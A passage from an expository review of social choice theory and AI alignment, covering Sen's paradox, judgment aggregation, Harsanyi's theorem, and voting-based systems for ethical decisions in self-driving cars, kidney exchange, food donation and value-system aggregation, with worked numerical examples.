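Paul's right over what he looks at rules out showing it only to him, since he prefers that neither of them see it. Lena's right rules out showing it to neither, since she prefers to see it herself. Both would rather show it only to Paul than only to Lena, so unanimity rules out the only remaining option, showing it only to Lena. The argument doesn't assume independence or a collective ranking, so the usual ways around Arrow's theorem don't help.

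The obvious remedy is to ignore people's preferences about what others look at. The assistant would then show the photograph only to Lena, even though both she and Paul would prefer another available outcome. Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people could waive a right when exercising it would lead to an outcome they like less. Paul might then agree to look at the photograph to spare Lena from seeing it, although he thinks looking is wrong.

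Such preferences are easier to ignore when they are tastes. Ethical preferences are largely about other people, so an agent that ignored preferences of that kind would have very little ethics left to learn. The paradox matters less for kidney allocation, because who gets the kidney is a public question and almost the only private one is whether a patient accepts it.

### Reasons as well as verdicts

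A hospital that turns a patient down should be able to explain why, so an agent making the decision may need a consistent set of reasons in addition to a verdict. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, studied how groups can form such sets. They began with a known puzzle about courts, called the doctrinal paradox. A defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges disagree:

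| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The conflict is worse in another of their examples, in which three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these claims, so each claim has a two-to-one majority, but all three workers oppose the purchase. An agent that reasoned from the majority's premises would buy the device against everyone's wishes.

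List and Pettit proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. They considered procedures that accept any combination of consistent individual judgments (universal domain), treat people alike (anonymity) and treat claims alike (systematicity). If the group must judge two independent claims and the claim that both are true, no such procedure can always produce consistent judgments on every claim and accept whatever follows logically from the claims it accepts.

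The case of the three judges shows why. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters determines whether the court accepts a claim. Two judges accept the contract, two accept the breach and two accept that the defendant is not liable. If two supporters are enough, the court accepts all three claims, which cannot all be true. If two are not enough, the court rejects "not liable" and has to accept "liable". But liability implies a contract and a breach, and the court has rejected both because they too have only two supporters.

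List and Pettit also considered what groups can give up:

| Condition given up | What the group does | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | Votes on the premises and derives the verdict | The verdict may be one that most people reject, and people may disagree about which claims are premises |
| Anonymity | Lets one person settle the matter | Other people's judgments stop counting |
| Completeness | Accepts only claims with very strong support | Many questions stay open |
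| Universal domain | Relies on people's judgments being similar enough | Nothing guarantees that they are |

For the court, with its three questions, "very strong support" means more than two thirds, so the judges would have to be unanimous. As for similarity, List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that majority voting gives consistent results if people can be lined up so that, for each claim, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. This condition is related to single-peaked preferences and is just as hard to guarantee.

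A kidney programme that asks the public only for verdicts avoids the paradox, but it can't assume that a consistent set of popular reasons supports those verdicts. If it asks only for reasons, the public may dislike the verdicts that follow. Asking about each issue at a different time doesn't solve the problem. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. When it votes on other spending in September, those decisions may already have committed it to cuts that most members oppose. An agent's designers could run into the same difficulty if they consult the public on one principle after another.

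### Adding up utilities

The economist John Harsanyi proved a more encouraging theorem in 1955. He used preferences between lotteries, which show how strongly a person prefers one option to another compared with a third. Iris, for example, might think that giving the kidney to B is exactly as good as a lottery with a 60% chance of giving it to A and a 40% chance of giving it to C. If we set her utility at 1 for A and 0 for C, her utility for B is 0.6. Economists call these numbers von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

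Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem's three assumptions. Each individual's ranking of lotteries follows expected utility theory, so that a lottery is worth the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The overall ranking follows the same theory. And if a lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, and better for somebody, it is better overall. The theorem also takes a fixed population for granted. It follows that the overall value W of an outcome x is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

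W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

Here uᵢ(x) is person i's utility for x, and every weight wᵢ is positive. (Adding a constant doesn't change the ranking.) Roughly, the reason is that two lotteries that are equally good for every individual must be equally good overall, so the overall value can depend only on individual utilities. Individual and overall values are both probability-weighted averages, and the only way to combine the individual values so that they always match the overall value is to add them with fixed weights.

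Here are some invented utilities for the three users. In the last row, Dana has twice the weight of the others.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Omar | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Dana | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum, equal weights | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Sum, Dana's weight doubled | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Either sum gives a ranking without cycles, but they choose different patients. The lotteries can't show which is right, because Dana's choices would be the same if her utilities ran from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. Her choices show how strong her preference for C over A is relative to her preference for A over B, but not relative to Omar's preference for B over C. Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 gives someone who hardly cares who gets the kidney as much influence as someone who cares deeply, so it is not neutral. Keeney, who derived a group utility function from conditions modelled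 on Arrow's, likewise found that somebody has to make these comparisons between people. Sen had shown that using utilities without such comparisons does not avoid Arrow's problem.

Harsanyi presented his theorem as a defence of utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total well-being. Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that the utilities in the theorem come from people's attitudes to lotteries and might not measure well-being at all. Greaves replies that the dispute is largely about words, because before decision theory "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning for Harsanyi to get wrong. The objection takes a different form for ethical preferences. Dana's utilities measure what moral risks she would take for the sake of patients with children. A designer who adds them to Omar's either gives more influence to people with more intense convictions or has to decide how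 much intensity should count.

The best-known objection about fairness is Peter Diamond's, from 1967. Suppose two patients have the same claim to one kidney, and a hospital can either give it to one of them outright or toss a coin. If giving it to either is equally good, expected utility theory implies that the toss is no better, since its value is the average of two equal numbers. Most people would say the toss is fairer. A designer can accommodate this by dropping expected utility theory for the overall ranking, but then the weighted sum no longer follows. Or the designer can count "received the kidney after a fair draw" and "received it outright" as different outcomes, which keeps the sum but requires asking people how the recipient should be chosen as well as who it should be.

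Following a unanimous preference is also harder to justify when there is risk, because everyone might favour the same policy on the basis of different and partly false beliefs about how long patients survive. Greaves cites Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont's argument that people have authority over their own tastes but that their beliefs about facts deserve less deference. Harsanyi's set-up avoids the problem by giving everyone the same probabilities. A kidney programme could do that with medical forecasts, if participants believed them.

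### Is alignment by voting impossible?

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies the theorems of Arrow and Sen to language models, which developers often train on people's comparisons of possible responses. Mishra concluded that no unique voting rule can align such a model with everyone democratically, and that universal alignment through this kind of training is impossible. Mishra recommended that developers instead align models narrowly with particular groups and publish the voting rules they use.

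That conclusion is stronger than Arrow's theorem supports. The theorem shows that no rule meets all five of his conditions, but usable rules still exist. Plurality, the Borda count and median grading always produce a result, if sometimes a tie, and a designer can name what each gives up and defend that choice. In Mishra's example, 30% of people rank three responses 1, 2, 3, another 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Plurality picks response 2, while a ranked-choice runoff picks response 1 by 55% to 45% (the paper reverses these results). Reasonable rules can therefore disagree, but a developer would still have grounds for choosing one of them.

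The theorem also concerns every set of preferences people could conceivably have. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) criticise classical guarantees of this kind for considering the worst case and ignoring how real preferences are distributed. If nearly everyone would give a kidney to a healthy 30-year-old rather than to a patient with a month to live, no theorem rules out a policy of doing so.

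In *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) studied systems that fit a statistical model to people's preferences and then apply a voting rule to the model's predictions. If majority preferences in the model never form a cycle, many well-known rules pick the same winner. They say that this result avoids many impossibilities, but it does so only because the assumption excludes the hard cases, where majority preferences do form a cycle. No such model can represent the 100 people who split 40–35–25 over patients A, B and C. A designer who fits one to their answers will get a clear winner and no warning that a majority preferred somebody else.

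Mishra is right that Arrow's conditions fall well short of democracy. The non-dictatorship condition prevents a rule from giving all the power to one person, but not to two people acting together. Guaranteeing everyone equal influence requires a stronger condition.

Sen proved only that rights and unanimity conflict for some sets of preferences, which doesn't support Mishra's inference that any model trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect. If Lena cared only about what she saw, showing the photograph to her alone would respect both users' rights, and there would be no alternative that both preferred. When rights and unanimity do conflict, an assistant can still follow each user's own settings. That means giving up unanimity in cases like Paul and Lena's, which many people would accept.

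The theorems also apply to a model aligned with only one small group. Sen's paradox can arise with two people and a majority cycle with three, so such a model can face the same conflicts as one aligned with everybody. Dividing people into groups helps only if the members of each group agree more with each other, or if each group can have its own outcome, which is impossible when they are deciding who gets a single kidney.

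Mishra's proposal to publish the voting rule is more convincing. Among the 100 people, plurality gives the kidney to A, the Borda count to B and the knockout to C. Unless the programme announces its rule before anyone knows which patients will be on the list, a patient who loses can't check whether it chose the rule for a good reason or because of who would win.

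## How have systems let many people's ethical choices vote, and how well did they work?

Despite the impossibility theorems, researchers built systems that combine many people's ethical choices. In 2017, Conitzer and his co-authors suggested letting models of people vote on their behalf. By the end of 2019, research groups had tried versions of this for self-driving cars and food donations, and tested a simpler way of pooling choices for kidney exchanges.

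### 1.3 million voters in one car

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system that decides whom a car with failed brakes should hit. They meant it as a last resort, for cases where the car can't avoid the crash and the law doesn't settle what it should do. The system works in four steps:

1. Collect comparisons. The researchers used the Moral Machine's data, which at that point covered 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors, or about 14 each.
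2. Fit a model to each visitor. The model describes an outcome by 23 numbers, such as how many children or doctors are involved, and estimates how much weight the visitor gives to each.
3. Average the weights of all 1.3 million models to get a single set.
4. When a dilemma comes up, score each possible outcome with the averaged weights and choose the one with the highest score.

The models resemble the Bradley-Terry model but use a normal curve. If one outcome scores one point higher than another under a visitor's weights, the model predicts the visitor will choose it 84% of the time.

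The third step saves time, since a car has a split second to decide and can't consult 1.3 million models. It also makes the choice between many voting rules irrelevant. To prove this, Noothigattu and colleagues defined swap-dominance. Outcome X swap-dominates outcome Z if every ranking that puts X above Z is at least as common as the same ranking with X and Z exchanged. With a third outcome Y, for instance, the ranking X, Y, Z must be at least as common as Z, Y, X. In the averaged model, the outcome with the highest score swap-dominates all the others. That outcome therefore wins or ties under any voting rule, such as plurality or the Borda count, that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking.

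The rules agree because the averaged model contains only random variation around one set of weights, not real disagreement. Averaging can also reverse a majority vote. If two people put X one point ahead of Z and a third puts Z three points ahead of X, Z is ahead by a third of a point on average. The system then chooses Z, although two of the three people prefer X.

Noothigattu and colleagues tested how often averaging changes the result. In 3,000 dilemmas, they compared the system's choice with the winner of a Borda count among rankings drawn from the individual models. The two matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Both sides of the comparison rely on the fitted models, so these figures don't show that the system predicts what people want. If those models misrepresent the visitors, the test can't detect it. The researchers acknowledged that they could not know what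 the real 1.3 million people would have chosen together.

The fitting step could be checked only on simulated voters. With 20 voters, 10 features and 30 answers each, the fitted models picked the right group winner 84.3% of the time. With 20 features, that fell to 74.6%. The Moral Machine models had 23 features and about 14 answers each, too few to determine one person's weights. Some errors should cancel out across so many people, and doubling the number of simulated voters raised accuracy to 89.3%. But the simulated voters followed the model's assumptions exactly, and real people may not.

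None of these tests measured whether the choices were ethically good. The weights cover gender and profession, and the researchers asked whether a car should consider them at all. They hoped designers would later add legal and ethical principles and use the vote only where those principles give no answer.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Freedman and colleagues used their survey scores only to break ties between plans with the maximum number of transplants, so a favoured patient can never displace two others. They thought allowing this would be wrong, because they had only asked people to choose between one patient and another.

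Suppose a patient with blood type A has a donor with type B, and two patients with type B each have a donor with type A. The first patient can swap donors with either of the others, which leaves one type B patient without a match. Ordinary software chooses between the two type B patients arbitrarily, whereas the adapted version chooses the one with the higher score.

How ties were broken affected which patients got a match. In simulations, both versions matched about 62% of pairs, but under the adapted version, patients with the highest score got a match nearly twice as often as those with the lowest score (aged 70, five drinks a day, skin cancer in remission). Almost all of the difference was among hard-to-match pairs, in which the patient had type O blood or the donor had type AB.

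Noothigattu and colleagues objected that this system involves no voting and that its scores don't measure how much good a transplant does. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that saving the young patient is worth nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues had the same worry about the scores, since their top profile scored over four times as much as the runner-up. The problem matters little for a system that only breaks ties, because the order of the scores produced nearly all of the effect in Freedman and colleagues' simulations. The size of the scores would matter a great deal if a system traded one patient against two.

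The simulations measured who gains and who loses, but not whether the gains are justified. Freedman and colleagues took no position on that and did not recommend using their scores. They had recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave them no medical advice on matters such as the prognosis for skin cancer in remission. They thought a real programme should involve patients, donors and surgeons. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), used survey data from the Duke University team and a statistical model that economists had developed to study car sales.

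### Voting on food deliveries

The most complete of these projects involved people with first-hand knowledge of the decisions. 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and caterers, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries. Employees called dispatchers decided where each donation went, and one dispatcher might handle over 100 donations on a busy day. Twenty percent of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations, mostly because of convenience. For example, dispatchers thought first of places they had used recently.

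Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, in *WeBuildAI* (2019), spent a year helping the people involved design an algorithm for these decisions. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, which differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last donation. Most then wrote their own scoring rule, giving points for each factor, and 13 answered another 50 to 100 comparisons. Fifteen people then looked at graphs of the model fitted to their choices and the rule they had written. Ten picked the fitted model as representing them better, and five picked their own rule.

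Going back and forth between cases and rules helped some people resolve their inconsistencies. One volunteer noticed that he had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided size shouldn't matter. But comparing cases and writing rules could also bring out different values in the same person. An employee's written rule favoured poor areas, while her comparisons gave more weight to travel time, because they made her think about daily operations. She chose the model fitted to her comparisons. An employee of a recipient organisation chose his written rule, because he thought policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his own case-by-case answers. The rule predicted only 76% of his answers to new questions, against 90% for the fitted model, so a designer who kept whichever model predicted best would have overruled him.

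For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the available recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. All but one participant thought that some groups should have more influence than others. Lee and colleagues averaged the shares they proposed:

| Group | Models | Share of the vote | Share per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
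| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |

Each employee therefore counted about five times as much as each person from a recipient organisation. Participants justified this by saying that the employees understood the whole operation. The clients who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explained that clients usually don't know where the food comes from and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. All but one of the participants were white. The researchers planned to recruit clients and members of minority groups later.

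To test the algorithm, they replayed 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its first choices with what the dispatchers had done:

| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 = all equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
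| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Picking recipients at random brought inequality down to 32, so spreading donations more evenly is not hard. It is more impressive that the voting models also sent more food to poorer areas and shortened the trips. This comes closer to measuring ethical quality than anything in the car or kidney studies, because it checks the outcomes against goals that all the groups shared. They wanted short trips and help for those in greater need, and disagreed mainly about the balance. Still, a replay can't show whether recipients would have accepted the food or volunteers would have signed up for the trips.

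Everyone Lee and colleagues interviewed about the result said that being consulted made the algorithm and the organisation seem fairer. But the study had no comparison group of people left out of the design, the interviewers belonged to the team that built the system, and eight of the 23 participants had dropped out. One volunteer considered the algorithm fair but trusted the organisation less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. The staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, and learned that many didn't.

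The design left the final decision to a dispatcher, who would see the top twelve recipients with an explanation of each ranking. Almost all participants approved of this, partly because a dispatcher knows things the algorithm doesn't account for, such as which pantry likes peaches for its pies. When Lee and colleagues published their results in November 2019, their next step was to use the system in daily operations.

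### Which voting rules survive wrong predictions

The food system consults each person's model separately for every donation, so the choice of voting rule matters again. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, call this approach virtual democracy. They point out that, unlike in ordinary elections, the votes are predictions and some of them are wrong, so they looked for rules that would probably give the same result with the predicted votes as with the true ones.

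They assumed that a predicted ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of options it puts in the wrong order:

Pr(predicted ranking) = φ^d / Z

Here *d* is the number of pairs in the wrong order, φ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the predictions are worse, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two options next to each other in someone's true ranking are swapped with probability φ / (1 + φ), which is 20% if φ is 0.25, and options far apart are almost never swapped.

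These errors can produce the wrong result under any rule that follows the majority's preferences whenever they form a ranking without cycles. Suppose 100 voters rank ten food pantries, and 55 of them put pantry X first and Y second, while the other 45 put Y first and X last. X beats Y by 55 to 45. If φ is 0.25, the models will wrongly predict that about 11 of the 55 prefer Y, but will make almost no mistakes about the 45, because they rank X and Y at opposite ends. The predicted result is then 56 to 44 in favour of Y. Adding more voters in the same proportions makes this wrong result more certain.

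Kahng and colleagues proved that the Borda count is much safer. If one option's average score is far enough ahead of another's, the probability that prediction errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. In their simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, errors never reversed any pair when the voters' true rankings were similar and φ was 0.3 or less.

In the pantry example, Y gets 845 points from the true votes and X gets 495, so the prediction errors are very unlikely to change the Borda result. But Y wins even without errors, although most voters prefer X. The Borda count is reliable here because it gives a lot of weight to the 45 people who put X last. One can defend that weighting, but the theorem doesn't justify it, because showing that the Borda count can cope with bad predictions doesn't show that it picks the right pantry.

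The proof also assumes that the errors in different people's models are independent. If every model uses a weighted sum but many people decide by thresholds, as half of the interviewees in the kidney study did, the models may all be wrong in the same direction, and adding voters won't cancel out the error. The theorem doesn't cover unequal votes either, and in the food system a mistake in one employee's model affects 15% of the total vote.

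Kahng and colleagues put the accuracy of the food models at about 90%. That seems a little high, because the 14 fitted models that Lee and colleagues tested on new questions averaged 83% and ranged from 56% to 94%. The written rules averaged 78%. These figures come from 14 people and are the only ones from the three projects that compare a voter's model with that voter's new answers.

### Asking what people would accept

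All of these systems look for the best option. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues instead ask which options a group should be willing to accept, in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026). Each person rates how good every option is and says which ones they find acceptable. The result is a list of permitted options, from which somebody else can choose later. The list may contain every option or none.

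They give three reasons for keeping an option off the list: too few people accept it, it burdens a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option is available. The first is easy to turn into a rule, such as requiring approval from at least half of the voters. For the second, they adapt an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin developed in the early 1980s, which lets a group block a share of the options proportional to its size.

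Suppose 100 people are considering ten policies for allocating kidneys, and 25 of them find policy P unacceptable. As a quarter of the voters, they can block P if they all prefer the same eight policies to it, because eight is more than three quarters of ten. Simply doubling everyone's blocking power would ensure that no policy passes without majority approval, but it would also double the power of every small group. Dong and colleagues prefer to compare the size of the group with the number of people who approve of P. The group can block P if

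size of group / number who approve of P > 1 − share of options the whole group prefers to P

If the other 75 people all approve of P, the group needs to agree on seven better policies. If only 55 approve, six are enough. If fewer than half of the voters approve of P, those who object can always block it together.

For the third reason, they compare the options two at a time, ignoring any differences between options that a voter finds acceptable. If at least one option is acceptable to everyone, this removes any option that somebody rejects.

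Dong and colleagues tried their rules on existing data, including the kidney preferences of 301 people. They generated 60 sets of 100 invented patients and checked which patients each rule would let through. Requiring majority approval was not enough to protect minorities, since in 37 of the 60 sets it let through a patient whom a group could have blocked under the proportional rule. In every set, the proportional rule alone let through somebody whom most people rejected, and in a typical set the least popular patient it let through had only 8% approval. Combining all three tests avoided both problems but usually left only one or a few of the 100 patients.

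Dong and colleagues inferred which patients each of the 301 people would accept. They counted a patient as acceptable to someone if that person's estimated weights gave the patient a score above zero, and a different cut-off could produce a different list. The experiment therefore shows how the rules behave on realistic preferences, but not what people would consent to if asked. The rules also assume that people answer honestly.

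The approach seems better suited to choosing policies than to choosing individual patients. A hospital could use it to rule out allocation policies that a large minority finds intolerable, and let doctors choose among the rest. Picking a recipient is harder, because the rule can leave no acceptable candidate. Moulin proved that this can happen whenever groups can block more than their proportional share, and the combined rule lets them block slightly more than that. Legislators can draft another option if none is acceptable, but an agent allocating a kidney needs a fallback because the organ must be transplanted soon.

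## Can people's values be combined instead of their choices?

The car and food systems gave weights to features such as the number of doctors in a crash or the length of a trip, but did not represent why people cared about those features. Other researchers try to work out the values behind each person's choices and combine those instead. An agent with a model of people's values could evaluate a new kind of option without a new survey and give reasons for its decisions.

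### What a value system contains

Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, write a value system as a list of values, a list of options, a matrix (a table of numbers) that links the two, and the person's priorities among the values. Some methods store the priorities as a ranking, others as weights that add up to 1. With weights, a person's score for an option *o* is

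score(o) = Σ w(v) · m(v, o)

Here w(v) is the weight of value *v*, and m(v, o) is the matrix entry for how far option *o* serves it.

Suppose Rosa and Leo both give a weight of 0.6 to benefit and 0.4 to urgency. They agree that patient A would benefit more from a kidney than patient B would, but only Rosa takes B's seven years on the waiting list as a sign of urgency.

| | Benefit (A, B) | Urgency (A, B) | Score of A | Score of B |
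|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 1.0, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Leo | 1.0, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

Rosa would choose B and Leo would choose A. They disagree only about what a long wait indicates, which a doctor might be able to settle. From their votes alone, they might seem to have different priorities.

*Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) gave an earlier version of this definition that also included how much *not* doing something serves or harms a value. For example, wearing black to a Western funeral shows respect, and not wearing it shows disrespect.

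### How researchers infer values

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) calls the whole process value inference and divides it into identification, estimation and aggregation.

Identification means finding the values relevant to a decision. General lists of human values are usually too broad for this. Liscio et al. (2022) developed Axies, a method that produces values specific to a context. A value missed during identification can't influence the result, just as dependants dropped out of Freedman and colleagues' kidney scores.

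Estimation means working out each person's value system. Choices alone are a poor guide because, as *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) points out, a single behaviour may reflect several values. Liscio and colleagues therefore recommend also using people's stated reasons.

In a 2020 consultation in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, residents divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained their choices in writing. The consultation's designers identified five values in the explanations: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. Siebert and colleagues then estimated each resident's value system. They started with the same matrix for everyone, recording which values were relevant to which policies, and corrected it wherever a resident's explanations conflicted with it. A value's importance was the total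 number of points the resident had given to the policies it was relevant to. If a resident gave four policies 30, 40, 10 and 20 points, a value relevant to all four scored 100, and a value relevant to only the first two scored 70. They also used the explanations to break ties. If cooperation and leadership tied, for example, cooperation ranked higher for a resident who had mentioned it but not leadership.

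Aggregation combines the individual value systems into one for the group. Liscio and colleagues imagine a woman, Amber, whose estimated value system differs noticeably from the group's. The list of values may have left out something she cares about, the software may have estimated her values wrongly, or she may really disagree with the others. Liscio and colleagues suggest that a software agent ask her questions to find out which. Finding out would be hard with a model that only predicts her votes.

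### Finding the middle

Lera-Leri and colleagues aggregate by looking for the value system that is closest to everyone's. They do this for each entry in the matrix and, separately, for people's priorities. If everyone has equal influence, the distance between a proposed consensus weight w and the individual weights wᵢ is

U_p = ( Σ |wᵢ − w|^p )^(1/p)

The method picks the consensus w that makes U_p smallest. The designer sets p, which can be any number from 1 to infinity. A higher p gives more weight to the largest disagreements. At p = 1 the consensus is the median of people's values, at p = 2 it is the mean, and when p is infinite it is halfway between the two most extreme values.

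Suppose Mira and Joel each give benefit a weight of 0.55 and Kofi gives it 0.10. Each person gives the rest of their weight to fairness. Option X serves only benefit and option Y serves only fairness, so Mira and Joel prefer X and Kofi prefers Y.

| p | Consensus weight on benefit | Score of X | Score of Y | Choice | Distance from Kofi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | X | 0.45 |
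| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Y | 0.30 |
| Infinite | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.675 | Y | 0.225 |

Only p = 1 leads to the option that two of the three people prefer. Averaging reverses the majority's choice here because Kofi's preference is much stronger than the other two people's. The same could happen in Noothigattu and colleagues' system for cars.

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 "utilitarian" and infinite p "egalitarian". The first label is misleading if utilitarianism means maximising the total of people's scores. When people share a matrix, scoring an option with their average weights is the same as averaging their individual scores. So p = 2, which averages the weights, maximises the total, which in this example is 1.80 for Y and 1.20 for X.

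### When similar values lead to different decisions

Mira and Joel might not object to a consensus weight of 0.40, which is fairly close to their own weights, until they saw the decisions it led to. Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, propose that designers compare decisions instead of weights. Under their principle of minimal decision divergence, the combined value system should lead to decisions as similar as possible to those based on people's own value systems. For example, if residents vote on a city's budget, each resident would fund a different set of projects based on their own values, and the consensus should fund a set as close as possible to all of these.

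For X and Y, any weight on benefit above 0.5 conflicts with one person's choice, and any weight below it conflicts with two. Minimising conflicts therefore gives the same result as a majority vote. Weights of 0.51 and 0.99 fit this one decision equally well, so a designer would need many varied decisions to narrow the range. The result would then be close to voting on every decision, except that a single set of weights has to produce all the outcomes. This rules out cycles because each option gets one score. Abia Alonso and colleagues left building such a method to later work.

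Aggregating the matrix and the priorities separately can produce a decision that everybody opposes, much as in the doctrinal paradox. Suppose Ravi and Joan both want policy X, which favours whoever has waited longest. Ravi cares mostly about urgency and thinks X serves it, while Joan cares mostly about fairness and thinks X serves that.

| | Weights (urgency, fairness) | How far X serves each | How far Y serves each | Score of X | Score of Y |
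|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravi | 0.9, 0.1 | 1, 0 | 0.2, 1 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Joan | 0.1, 0.9 | 0, 1 | 1, 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Both people strongly prefer X, but their averaged value system chooses Y. A simple vote would have avoided this mistake. The kidney interviews suggest that such cases could be common, because people who cared about waiting time did so for different reasons.

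The result can also depend on units. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that different formulas can represent the same value system. Suppose one person gives a weight of 0.9 to years of life gained and 0.1 to years waited, and another does the reverse. Averaging their weights makes a year gained count as much as a year waited. If the designer measures waiting in months and rescales each person's weights to add up to 1, the first person's become 0.99 and 0.01, and the second's become 0.57 and 0.43. Averaging those makes a year of waiting count more than three times as much as a year of life, even though neither person's preferences have changed. Scoring every value from 0 to 1 avoids this problem, but somebody still has to decide what 0 and 1 stand for.

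### Energy policy in a Dutch municipality

Lera-Leri and colleagues applied their method to 795 of the value systems from Súdwest-Fryslân. The table shows each value's average position in the combined ranking, where 1 is the most important.

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
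| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Infinite | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Going from p = 1 to infinite p reduced the largest gap between a resident's ranking and the consensus from three places to two, and raised the average gap by only 8%. But the result was a five-way tie, which gives a policymaker no guidance.

The two combined matrices were worse, because an agent could not use either to choose a policy. An individual's matrix contained a 1 if a value was relevant to a policy for that person and a 0 otherwise. At p = 1, every entry in the combined matrix was 0, because no value was relevant to any policy for a majority of residents. With infinite p, every entry was 0.5, because for each pair of a value and a policy, at least one resident had a 1 and at least one had a 0.

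The mean was more informative. Leadership was relevant to having the municipality take charge for 45.2% of residents, self-determination was relevant to residents generating their own energy for 39.6%, and nature was relevant to building large plants in a few places for 34.9%. So the method failed at the two settings with the clearest ethical interpretation and worked at the mean, which lies between them. Graded answers, rather than ones and zeros, would probably have made the failure less extreme.

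### Religion in 34 European countries

In the second case study, Lera-Leri and colleagues treated 34 countries as individuals, using data from the European Values Study, a large survey. They took the share of people in each country who considered religion important as that country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness. They calculated the consensus twice, once weighting all countries equally and once weighting them by population. Religiosity takes priority if the consensus is above 0.5.

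| p | Equal influence | Influence by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| Infinite | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When larger countries have more influence, permissiveness comes first at p = 2 and religiosity at p = 3. The combined judgment of same-sex parenting also changes, from slightly positive at p = 1 to negative at infinite p. A designer could therefore get either priority from the same survey by changing p and defend it as a consensus.

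With infinite p, population no longer matters. The consensus of 0.580 is halfway between Georgia, at 0.94, and the Czech Republic, at 0.22, and the other 32 countries have no effect on it. Liscio and colleagues warn that a single false report can significantly change such a result. If Georgia had reported 1.00, the consensus would have risen to 0.61.

Lera-Leri and colleagues meant this as a simplified illustration, and the data should be interpreted cautiously. The share of a population that considers religion important measures how many people hold a view, not how strongly the country prefers one value to another. In these data, a country split evenly between devout and secular people looks the same as one where everybody is indifferent.

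### Who should choose p?

Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend p = 1 when people broadly agree, and a higher p when opinion is polarised or a minority needs special care. Their example is replacing stairs with ramps, which helps a few people a great deal. However, a high p protects whoever is furthest from everyone else, for whatever reason. That person may be someone who thinks ramps are a waste of money, while people who use wheelchairs may have quite ordinary priorities. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes aggregation as another value-laden step, in which different methods benefit different people.

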